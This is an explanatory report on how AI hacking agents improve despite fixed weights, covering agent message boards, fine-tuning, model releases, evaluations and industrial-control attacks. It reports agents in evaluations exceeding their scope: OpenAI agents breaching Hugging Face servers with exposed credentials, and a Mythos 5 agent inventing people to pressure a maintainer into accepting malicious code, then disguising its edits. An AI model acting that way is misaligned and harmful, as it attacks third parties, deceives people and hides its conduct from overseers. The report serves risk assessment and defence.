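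Anyone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test could have corrected this false belief in one sentence. The agents couldn't easily check it, because submitting an answer ended the run. A false entry in an agent's notes can mislead that agent's later sessions, but this belief misled hundreds of agents at once.

### One discovery, hundreds of agents

The message board let agents use discoveries that they had not made. The main ones on the way into Hugging Face were as follows.

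| Date | What one agent found | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | A place to leave messages for other agents | More than 50 agents were posting within hours |
| 10 July | Working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online | They sought access to private datasets |
| 11 July, early morning | A way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files | A second agent reproduced it, and hundreds turned to the attack |
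| 11 July, afternoon | A way to run commands on a server | They spread through the network and divided up the work |

An agent could use a method it read in a message without any change to its weights. Its weights were much the same as the sender's, so it usually had the skill to apply the method once it knew the facts. Agents also shared more than 5,000 files, many of them code, so others did not have to rebuild tools from descriptions.

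This can matter a great deal when an attack needs several discoveries in a row. Suppose it needs $k$ discoveries, and each of $n$ agents has an independent probability $p$ of making any one of them. If the agents work alone, the chance that at least one of them makes all $k$ is

$$1-(1-p^k)^n.$$

If every discovery becomes available to all the agents, the group needs only one success at each stage, and its chance is

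$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k.$$

With 700 agents, three discoveries and $p=1\%$, the chance is about 0.07% without sharing and 99.7% with it.

The real agents didn't fit this model neatly. Copies of one AI model tend to miss the same things, so their attempts are not independent. One agent found both the credentials and the way to read files, which suggests that a capable agent with enough time might have got far alone. OpenAI appears to attribute the main chain of the attack to a single instance of its research model.

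One GPT-5.6 Sol agent is a small-scale example of the benefit. It reproduced the method for running commands and used it to get onto a different Hugging Face worker. The system refused it access when it tried to go further into the network, so it still needed another way forward.

### Doing without an operator

In GTG-1002's campaign, human operators had to check Claude's claims. The agents on the board sometimes did this work themselves by testing each other's claims. For example, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated its secret strings, and another confirmed the idea against its own target.

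The agents also handed work over to each other. The agent that founded the board was running short of budget when a newcomer with the same task and a far larger budget asked for its notes. The founder posted a file of findings and unfinished projects, which the newcomer used to skip work the founder had already done. The newcomer then became a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board.

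Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. A lone agent can't learn from a mistake that ends its run, but a group can if the result reaches the board. Criminals could exploit this by letting some agents get caught and giving the others a record of what triggered the alarm.

But the agents were often poorly organised. They overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time, though they admit it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of the reading, and warn that it may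 have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

On 19 July, about a week after most of the central agents in the Hugging Face attack had stopped running, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to a service inside OpenAI. A discovery had thus passed between models with different weights.

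### What training had already supplied

The weights were fixed during the evaluation, but earlier training had prepared the research model for some of what it did. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in the same shared service, and some also used exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI says it trained the research model while this kind of message board was available. Some training runs rewarded agents for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and such probing became more common.

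With the board, the agents were therefore probably repeating a habit from training in a very similar environment rather than inventing something new. The move through Hugging Face's internal systems is better evidence of learning on the target, since OpenAI reports no training on those systems.

The results also apply only partly to ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyber misuse. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original rate. Customers are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour by accident. A criminal who wanted such an attack would try to get around the safeguards, but would not have this research model, which OpenAI never released. Few criminals could afford to run tens of thousands of agents.

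### The other evaluations that reached real targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic had not intended to test the models on real organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Their weights were presumably fixed, since they were being evaluated. The breaches alone don't show how much the agents had to learn about the networks they entered.

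AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, when it ran seven models on two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents had not escaped. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

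These models were also under evaluation, and the agents chose the outside targets themselves. Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the code. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left on the code-sharing site GitHub, which shows that agents can share discoveries through an ordinary public website.

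The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, though a maintainer who has caught one suspicious contribution will look more closely at the next.

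## Fine-tuning and revising the agent between operations

After a failed attack, the attacker can read the logs, work out what went wrong and change the agent before using it again, even if the agent retains no memory of the attack. The attacker can change the prompt, the scaffold or, through fine-tuning, the weights. An agent whose weights are frozen during every operation can therefore still get better from one operation to the next.

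Fine-tuning or revising an agent between operations is much slower than learning during one. The lessons come too late for the intrusion that produced them, so they help only with attacks on similar targets or with a second attempt on the same target, if its owner hasn't fixed the weakness by then.

Suppose that revising the agent costs $C$, that it raises the chance of success against each similar target from $p$ to $q$, and that each success is worth $V$. With $m$ such targets left to attack, the revision pays if

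$$m(q-p)V > C.$$

Raising an agent's success rate by one percentage point gives a criminal who attacks 5,000 websites 50 more break-ins, but it helps a spy agency very little if the agency has a single chance at one ministry. The agency also has no earlier attempt on that ministry to learn from. It can send an agent that has practised elsewhere, but the agent must learn the peculiarities of the ministry's network once it is inside.

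### What $36 of computing bought

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without help from experts or stronger models. The agent ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights. The main benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students, in which the agent must find a secret string. The researchers dropped ten unsolvable puzzles, used 54 for development and kept 36 for testing.

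The study compared five kinds of improvement. The budget was eight hours of computing time on one H100, a chip used in AI data centres, and that time cost less than $36.

| Improvement | What changes | Result on the 36 test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing; the agent starts again | Unsolved puzzles fell from 15.1 to 7.3 on average over ten attempts |
| Longer attempts | The number of rounds allowed | Single attempts stopped improving at 40 rounds |
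| Prompt revision | The task prompt, after each failure | Unsolved puzzles fell from 16.2 to 6.7 over ten attempts |
| Scaffold revision | The steps the agent follows | Better than the original, but with very uneven progress |
| Self-training | The weights | Better than the original model, however many attempts it had |

The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt. The best method, prompt revision, raised this to over 81%. With this method, the model read the record of its last failure and wrote itself advice for the next attempt.

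However, this comparison is between one attempt and many, and most of the gain came from the extra attempts. After ten attempts, the agent with revised prompts had 6.7 of the 36 puzzles unsolved, and the agent that started again without revisions had 7.3. Revising the prompts therefore reduced the number of unsolved puzzles by only about 0.6, although the agent with revised prompts had also done slightly worse on its first attempt.

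Self-training was the only method that changed the weights. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the development puzzles, and it then did better on test puzzles it had not practised. Longer training made its attempts too similar, so making repeated attempts helped less. The process took 7.1 of the eight hours available.

Such training needs successes to learn from. On a harder set of 200 university competition challenges, the same model solved only six or seven in an average run, so it would have had few examples there and none for the kinds of challenge it always failed. Self-training probably makes a model more reliable at things it can already do sometimes, which could help a lot in a 32-step intrusion, but it probably doesn't teach the model techniques it lacks.

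The scores themselves are out of date. The model solved under 7% of Cybench, another set of competition challenges, in an average run. By February 2026, the state of the art on that benchmark was 55%, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

### Targets that can and cannot be reset

How much an attacker gains from these methods depends on whether a failed attempt has lasting effects. Wei and colleagues call a setting non-stateful if the attacker can restore its starting condition or has many identical copies, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. In a stateful setting, the effects of earlier actions persist, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords.

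All five methods work if the attacker can reset the target. Otherwise, the attacker gets only one attempt and can't repeat it or revise the prompt after a failure. The attacker can still make that attempt longer, and can also improve the scaffold or the weights beforehand on other material.

The study did not include a target that reacted to failed attacks. It represented the stateful setting by counting only single attempts at the same puzzles, which captures the loss of retries but not the other consequences of failing. For example, a real owner may change the passwords or watch more closely after a failed attack.

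Most real attacks mix the two settings. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the software as many times as needed, then use it once on the real server. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. Such testing helps only to the extent that the copy resembles the target. For example, GLM 5.3's PHP exploit worked on its local copy but not on the server.

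### Knowing whether an attempt worked

Fine-tuning a model on its own attempts requires separating the good attempts from the bad ones. A program can do this thousands of times at almost no cost if success produces a clear signal, such as the secret string in a competition puzzle. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually well suited to self-improvement for this reason, and because the possible profits justify spending a lot on computing. Their argument fits exploit-writing well, and it also fits XBOW's bounty hunting, where ordinary code confirmed many of the findings and the company used records of the runs to improve its models.

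Fine-tuning an agent on its results works much less well for long intrusions than for short tasks. Thousands of commands may lead to a single result, which doesn't show which commands helped. An intruder who loses access often can't tell how the intrusion was detected, and a program can't easily judge whether a stolen document is useful intelligence.

Successes may also be scarce. GTG-1002 got into four organisations at most, so its campaign would have supplied far fewer successful examples than the 33 that Wei and colleagues used for much simpler tasks. Its records also contained Claude's false claims of access, and a model trained on those might have learned to make more. A criminal who steals passwords from thousands of badly protected systems has a much better supply of examples, because a program can check each password by trying it.

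*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) identifies the same lack of complete records of multi-step attacks, particularly of failures, as the main obstacle to training security models. It proposes generating the records by having models test systems against each other.

### Models trained for security work

That paper also compares six frontier models with two specialised ones. Without access to source code, the frontier models found 4 to 8% of the known flaws, or 10 to 19% with extra security tools. The specialised agents detected more than 50% within each family of flaws, which is a slightly different measure. The paper credits the agents' built-in testing method, not their size. This is weak evidence for changing weights, because a testing method can be part of the scaffold. The authors also work for a company with an interest in specialised models.

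*Pen-Strategist* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, between a model before and after fine-tuning. Training improved the model's predictions of the right strategy in a penetration test by about 87%. The fine-tuned model also beat every commercial model tested, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, though that was no longer among Anthropic's best models by then. Choosing a strategy on a written test is also much easier than carrying it out on a network that may respond unexpectedly.

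*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training raised three open models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for triggering known software flaws, by an average of 23.76%. The best model's reported score of 63.24% placed it tenth on the public leaderboard on 1 September. If the result holds up, a small team (this one had seven people) can make an open model considerably better at one part of hacking, though not good enough to lead the field. The result doesn't show how such a model would perform inside a large network.

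Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train offensive agents too and stop relying on agents that follow a fixed workflow. They would confine these offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and pass on only what defenders need. They reason that safeguards can't stop an attacker who controls the model, and that some attackers may be AI experts.

### Who can change the weights

A developer can retrain its own model at any time, and its customers get the result with the next release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that customers can't retrain a closed model such as Claude themselves, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can adjust it.

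Small adjustments to a model are quick and cheap. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model write insecure code reliably. Teaching a model to break into networks is presumably far harder, so an attacker who wants a capable agent depends heavily on how good the open model was to begin with.

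In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

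AISI thinks its estimate slightly understates the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An attacker who fine-tuned one might narrow the gap with closed models further. But the open models had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI says it can't predict from its result whether open models will repeat those jumps.

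AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the open model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished the range in one run out of ten. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so a lag of around five months still looks about right for that task. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading US models, and failed to run its own code on the target for any of the 41 flaws, while the US models did so for 20.

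The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned partly from Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. This is speculative and rests on a US official's accusation. If it is right, the model's weakness at hacking comes partly from a gap in its training data, which further training on security tasks could partly fill.

### What attackers have done so far

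As far as anyone has reported, none of the real attacks described so far used a model that the attacker had fine-tuned on data from earlier operations. The closest case is OpenAI's research model, which had learned from training runs in which agents probed systems they were supposed to leave alone. But OpenAI did that training itself and did not mean to prepare an attack.

Warnings about attackers tend to describe what attackers could do. In an interview with Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine, an executive of Palo Alto Networks said that states and criminal groups could now retrain open-weight models without restriction and turn them into weapons. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells protection, and the published opening of the interview contains no actual case.

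Attackers revise parts of their agents other than the weights. Help Net Security reports that some have built their own scaffolds, and that one group linked to China was developing an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which a Chinese bug-bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on puts expert experience into the model's context, so the attacker gets some of the benefit of a specialised model without training one.

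Criminals also have an economic reason not to train models. Many use commercial models, often through stolen accounts, and Help Net Security reports that victims have faced charges of more than $100,000 in a day. An attacker with access to someone else's frontier model gains little by fine-tuning a weaker one. Google found that even Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to be an independent model, relied on commercial ones.

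The evidence is still biased towards attackers who don't fine-tune. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers, but the logs came from tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose users mostly rely on cloud models. Fine-tuning happens on hardware that the attacker owns or rents, so it leaves no trace in the victim's network. Investigators would probably learn of it only by recovering the attacker's files, as Google did with exploit_agent. An operator who runs a local model, as exploit_agent's did, could fine-tune it without any AI company noticing.

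## Gains that arrive with new models

Attackers can get better weights without training a model, because AI developers release new models every few months. An attacker who switches to the latest one gets whatever skill its training added. Between releases the model stays the same, however many networks it has been used against, so the agent's skill rises in steps, on the developer's schedule. How far this makes up for the model not learning from its own operations depends on how large the steps are and whether one comes while the attacker still needs it.

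### How AISI measures the pace

AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks come from a suite of narrow cyber challenges in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* gives the number of challenges as 95. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

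Each model then attempts the tasks with a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. From the success rates, AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

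$$h(t)=h_0\cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the later figure doesn't depend on one unusual release.

Other researchers have found similar rates. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an estimate Peters made in June 2025 from five benchmarks, with one attempt per task. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had help from only ten security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's results, which cover software engineering rather than hacking.

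| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 months since 2019 |
| METR's data, as calculated by AISI | Software | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

Peters estimated about five months well before AISI published its estimate of eight, so AISI's revision may partly reflect better measurement of an existing pace. The agreement between the recent figures is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be, because Peters and Lyptus both borrowed METR's method and all the researchers measured many of the same models.

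*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique from October 2026, reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If cyber tasks have a similar kink, measured progress could speed up or slow down as models pass through that range, even if underlying progress is steady. Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes, was in the middle of that range.

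### Two models above both trends

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends implied. At a doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 would have become about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview instead completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

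We can't tell how far above the trend the two models are, because AISI's suite has no tasks hard enough to make them fail regularly. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that reliably solves 80% of tasks of this length and always fails the other 20% would still have a $0.8^6\approx 26\%$ chance of solving all six that AISI chose. Repeating the same six tasks would not expose the weakness. AISI also timed few experts on them, so the hours assigned to them could be wrong.

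AISI therefore left open whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The Straits Times reports that in December 2026 AISI wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". This is weak evidence of continued acceleration, because a suite that the best models have nearly exhausted would not reveal a slowdown. AISI's forecasting record is stronger evidence. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

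### A six-week campaign

Suppose an attacker works on one organisation for six weeks, or about 1.38 months, and could somehow switch to a slightly better model every day. With doubling times of 4.7 and 8 months, the length of task the agent could manage would grow by factors of

$$2^{1.38/4.7}\approx 1.23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{1.38/8}\approx 1.13.$$

An agent that could handle one-hour tasks at the start could handle tasks of 74 or 68 minutes at the end. This is a small gain, and a person who spent six weeks studying the same network might well improve more on that network.

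Attackers can switch models only when a new one is released, however, and a single release can matter far more than these averages suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, solved it in every run it could finish. An attacker who started with GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-August 2026 would have gained nothing for over two weeks, and then, with full access to the new model, might have gone from no chance of solving such a network to a very good one.

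These results are compatible with a smooth average trend. A time horizon combines results from many separate tasks, whereas an intrusion is a sequence of steps in which one missing skill can block everything after it. A modest general improvement can therefore let a new model complete an intrusion that its predecessor couldn't, while another improvement of the same size might make no difference if it doesn't include the missing skill.

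Irregular's comparison of the same two models shows that gains can be uneven across skills. Average success on its individual challenges rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. Success in evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%, so an attacker whose main problem was getting caught would have gained little from the upgrade.

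A release can also make an attack faster without making it more likely to succeed. GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect record on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median solve time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If a defender would remove an intruder after 24 hours, only the newer model's median run would finish in time.

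Whether a new model comes out during a campaign also depends on luck. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about 11 weeks later. If releases were evenly spaced at that interval, a six-week campaign starting on a random day would have a 6 in 11 chance (about 55%) of including one. An attacker who follows several developers would see more releases, though many would be no better than the model already in use.

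### The same name with different weights

A developer can also improve a model without announcing a new one. Training produces a series of saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a developer may replace one checkpoint with a later one under the same name. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its first tests. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one. It was also the first model to solve the industrial range Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

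The sample is small, but AISI reasonably concluded that a model's ability can improve notably without a new release. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic gave the checkpoint to the partners who had access to the model.

Someone who uses a model through a company's servers doesn't control which checkpoint the company serves, so an agent could become more skilled halfway through a campaign without its operator doing anything. Its weights would then have changed during the campaign, but the new weights would contain nothing learned from the operation. An attacker who runs a downloaded model keeps the same weights until they replace the file.

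The checkpoint effect also makes the steps in published trends look larger than the steps some users experience. If a developer improves a model twice between two public tests, outsiders see one jump instead of two smaller ones.

### Putting a new model into an old scaffold

Replacing the model in an agent can be as simple as changing a name in a configuration file. The new model receives the same instructions and tools as the old one. AISI's time horizons come close to measuring the effect of this swap, because AISI ran different models under similar conditions. Bouchari and colleagues tested the swap more directly and found that their simplest agent solved about twice as many web challenges with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.1.

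New models also help find flaws. The Decoder reports that a team of ten experts at XBOW compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and found that the newer model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities. With source code access as well, it missed 55% fewer.

For an attacker who relies on commercial models, though, an upgrade may bring stricter safeguards along with better skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths. These percentages don't measure how often a real attacker would fail, because a persistent one would look for requests that still work. But an agent that needs the model to comply with thousands of harmful requests has to find wordings that work reliably,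 and OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Attackers who use open-weight models avoid that problem but must wait for open models to catch up. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, citing AISI, puts this lag at four to six months and expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

### Whether a new model can replace learning

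One reading of this evidence is that regularly replacing the model can substitute for learning by the agent. The developer's training adds the skill that the agent failed to acquire on the target, so the attacker only has to wait for the next model. Zero Energy supports this reading well, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded there with no more information than GPT-5.6 Sol had. A criminal group that attacks hundreds of companies a year would benefit from every such improvement, even if its agent learned nothing from earlier victims.

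On the other reading, a new model brings general skill but no knowledge of the particular target. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, an August 2026 paper on open-weight models, explains that time lets attackers build up knowledge of the field they are attacking, wait for favourable conditions and learn from failed attempts. The developer of a new model has no access to that experience, so training can't have put it into the weights.

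The second point is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because the attacker can give the new model the old one's notes. The new model then has both better skills and its predecessor's knowledge of the target. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Even without notes, starting over can be quick. GPT-6.2 Astra began with no knowledge of Zero Energy beyond its goal and typically needed less than a day.

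Old notes can also mislead a better model. A note that a service is secure may mean only that the weaker model couldn't break into it. The new model should ideally retest such conclusions while trusting plain facts such as machine names. On a closely watched network, however, each retest increases the risk of detection, and starting over increases it even more.

The first reading is therefore convincing for attackers who can wait or who have many similar targets. It is much weaker for an attacker with one target and a short deadline, who needs a new model to be released in time and to improve the particular skill the attacker lacks. A new model also can't provide skills that can only be learned by practising on one organisation's systems, because no developer trains on those systems.

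### What tests before release can catch

Fixed weights make testing before release more useful. If the developer releases the same checkpoint that evaluators tested, later use will not add new skills to its weights. According to Constantin, AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and tested it for four days in November 2026, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Such a test can show that a model is dangerous while its developer can still limit access or strengthen its safeguards.

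In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets the threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating, and AISI said its Zero Energy results supported it.

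But the threshold describes what a model can do, while a test measures what a model did with one scaffold and one budget. The token budget alone can make a large difference. In the Lyptus study, raising it from two million to ten million tokens increased the same model's time horizon at 50% reliability from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, new models would need about

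$$5.7\times\log_2\frac{10.5}{3.1}\approx 10\text{ months}$$

to bring the same gain. An attacker can get it on the day of release by paying for more tokens.

Scaffolds also keep improving after a model is released. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a May 2026 paper on AI governance, argues that policy focused on restricting individual models overlooks this improvement. It cites AgentFlow, a study in which an automated search for better scaffolds contributed a lot to an open-weight model's performance, and notes that published scaffolds soon become available to everyone. The paper acknowledges that restrictions gain some time, but argues that they gain less than policymakers suppose. This seems right for skills that several models share, but is less convincing for networks like Zero Energy, where changing the model turned complete failure into complete success.

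Success in a test is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure is. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, so its weights were good enough under the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not break in with the scaffold and budget it had. AISI says that better scaffolding, more tokens or a person steering the agent could improve its results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

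Results also depend on the target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the evaluators used different systems, but a company that read only one could easily misjudge its own risk. According to Mathur, AISI plans to test future versions of the range from starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should help separate skill at breaking in from skill at moving around once inside.

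Some dangers would be hard to catch before release even with an excellent scaffold. A four-day test can't include a six-week campaign, and evaluators can't try every tool that attackers will build over the following year. But they can repeat their tests on the same weights when better scaffolds appear. If the results are worse than expected, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded it.

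## Industrial and undocumented systems

Frozen weights are most likely to limit attackers on machinery and software unlike anything in the training data, such as one organisation's private systems. But an agent may still be able to read an unfamiliar system's manual or experiment with it, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to protect a system.

### Four conditions

An attacker would need to learn through changes to the model's weights only if four conditions held together:

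1. The system's behaviour is absent from the training data.
2. The agent cannot read about the system or look it up during the operation.
3. The agent cannot probe the system without causing damage or alerting someone.
4. The system is too intricate for notes to capture.

Each condition rules out one way a frozen-weight agent could succeed: already knowing the system, reading about it, probing it, or writing down what it finds. An attacker with a private copy of the system can probe it freely, so the condition on probing does not hold.

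An attacker that can neither read about a system nor experiment on it can learn almost only by watching it run, and this would also handicap an attacker whose weights did change. The argument from frozen weights therefore holds only for a system that an attacker could master by watching it for weeks, but whose lessons would not fit into notes. Experienced plant operators seem to have this kind of knowledge when they can tell from a slight change in sound that a pump is failing.

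### How industrial systems differ from office networks

An industrial control system runs a physical process, such as treating water or distributing electricity. Its equipment is called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The central components are programmable logic controllers, small computers wired to sensors and machinery. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller repeatedly reads its sensors, applies its program, and sends commands to pumps or heaters. If an intruder changes a value, the controller may overwrite it in the next cycle.

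Manufacturers also use their own protocols, the rules machines follow to exchange messages. The same pump may have a name on one controller and a number on another. Engineers at each site decide which number stands for which pump, and their list is very unlikely to be in any training set. Operators often can't interrupt the industrial process. Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes such systems as infrastructure that "can't simply be rebooted or patched on the fly".

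Attacks with physical effects are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. One reason is that deliberately breaking machinery takes engineering knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer by changing settings in its refrigeration system. Sending commands to such equipment is easy, but the intruder also had to know which settings would ruin it. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants, has a coding mistake that makes it delete itself before it does any harm, and the part meant to do the damage is unfinished.

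Human attackers can need years in an industry to learn how its processes work, but a language model probably has much of this knowledge from training, because textbooks cover subjects such as refrigeration and water treatment. The model mainly lacks the details of the particular site.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power grid

Two well-studied human operations show how skilled attackers filled that gap. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its makers had to learn how the plant's equipment was arranged, how the centrifuges behaved under stress, and what the operators would see on their screens. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist, analysed the code in a 2011 journal article and found that it acted only on a configuration matching its intended target. Symantec later traced early versions back to about 2005,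 so the work took years.

No government has officially described how Stuxnet's makers tested it. But the code had to work without supervision in a plant cut off from the internet, so they almost certainly tested it on similar equipment elsewhere.

In December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for several hours. The US government concluded that they had probably carried out extensive reconnaissance first. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, in a 2016 analysis for the SANS Institute and the US power industry's information-sharing centre, estimated that the intruders had been inside the networks for six months or more. In that time they learned to use the companies' own control software, so much of their learning took place inside the target networks. The three analysts also judged that the intruders had tested one destructive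 part of the attack on their own equipment.

A year later, attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that they had also hoped to cause lasting damage, but that a programming mistake had disabled the component meant to do so. A test on a faithful copy of the target system would probably have exposed the mistake.

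Dragos attributes both outages to a group it calls ELECTRUM. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that a second group, KAMACITE, has historically gained access to networks on ELECTRUM's behalf. If so, the people who broke in could pass what they learned to others, much as AI agents pass on notes.

In both countries, the attackers needed time to prepare and facts about the site. They seem to have gathered many of the facts from the target and done much of their practice elsewhere. Neither case shows that they needed a skill they could learn only on the target. But the attackers in Ukraine prepared for months, far longer than any test of an AI agent has lasted.

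### Results on Cooling Tower

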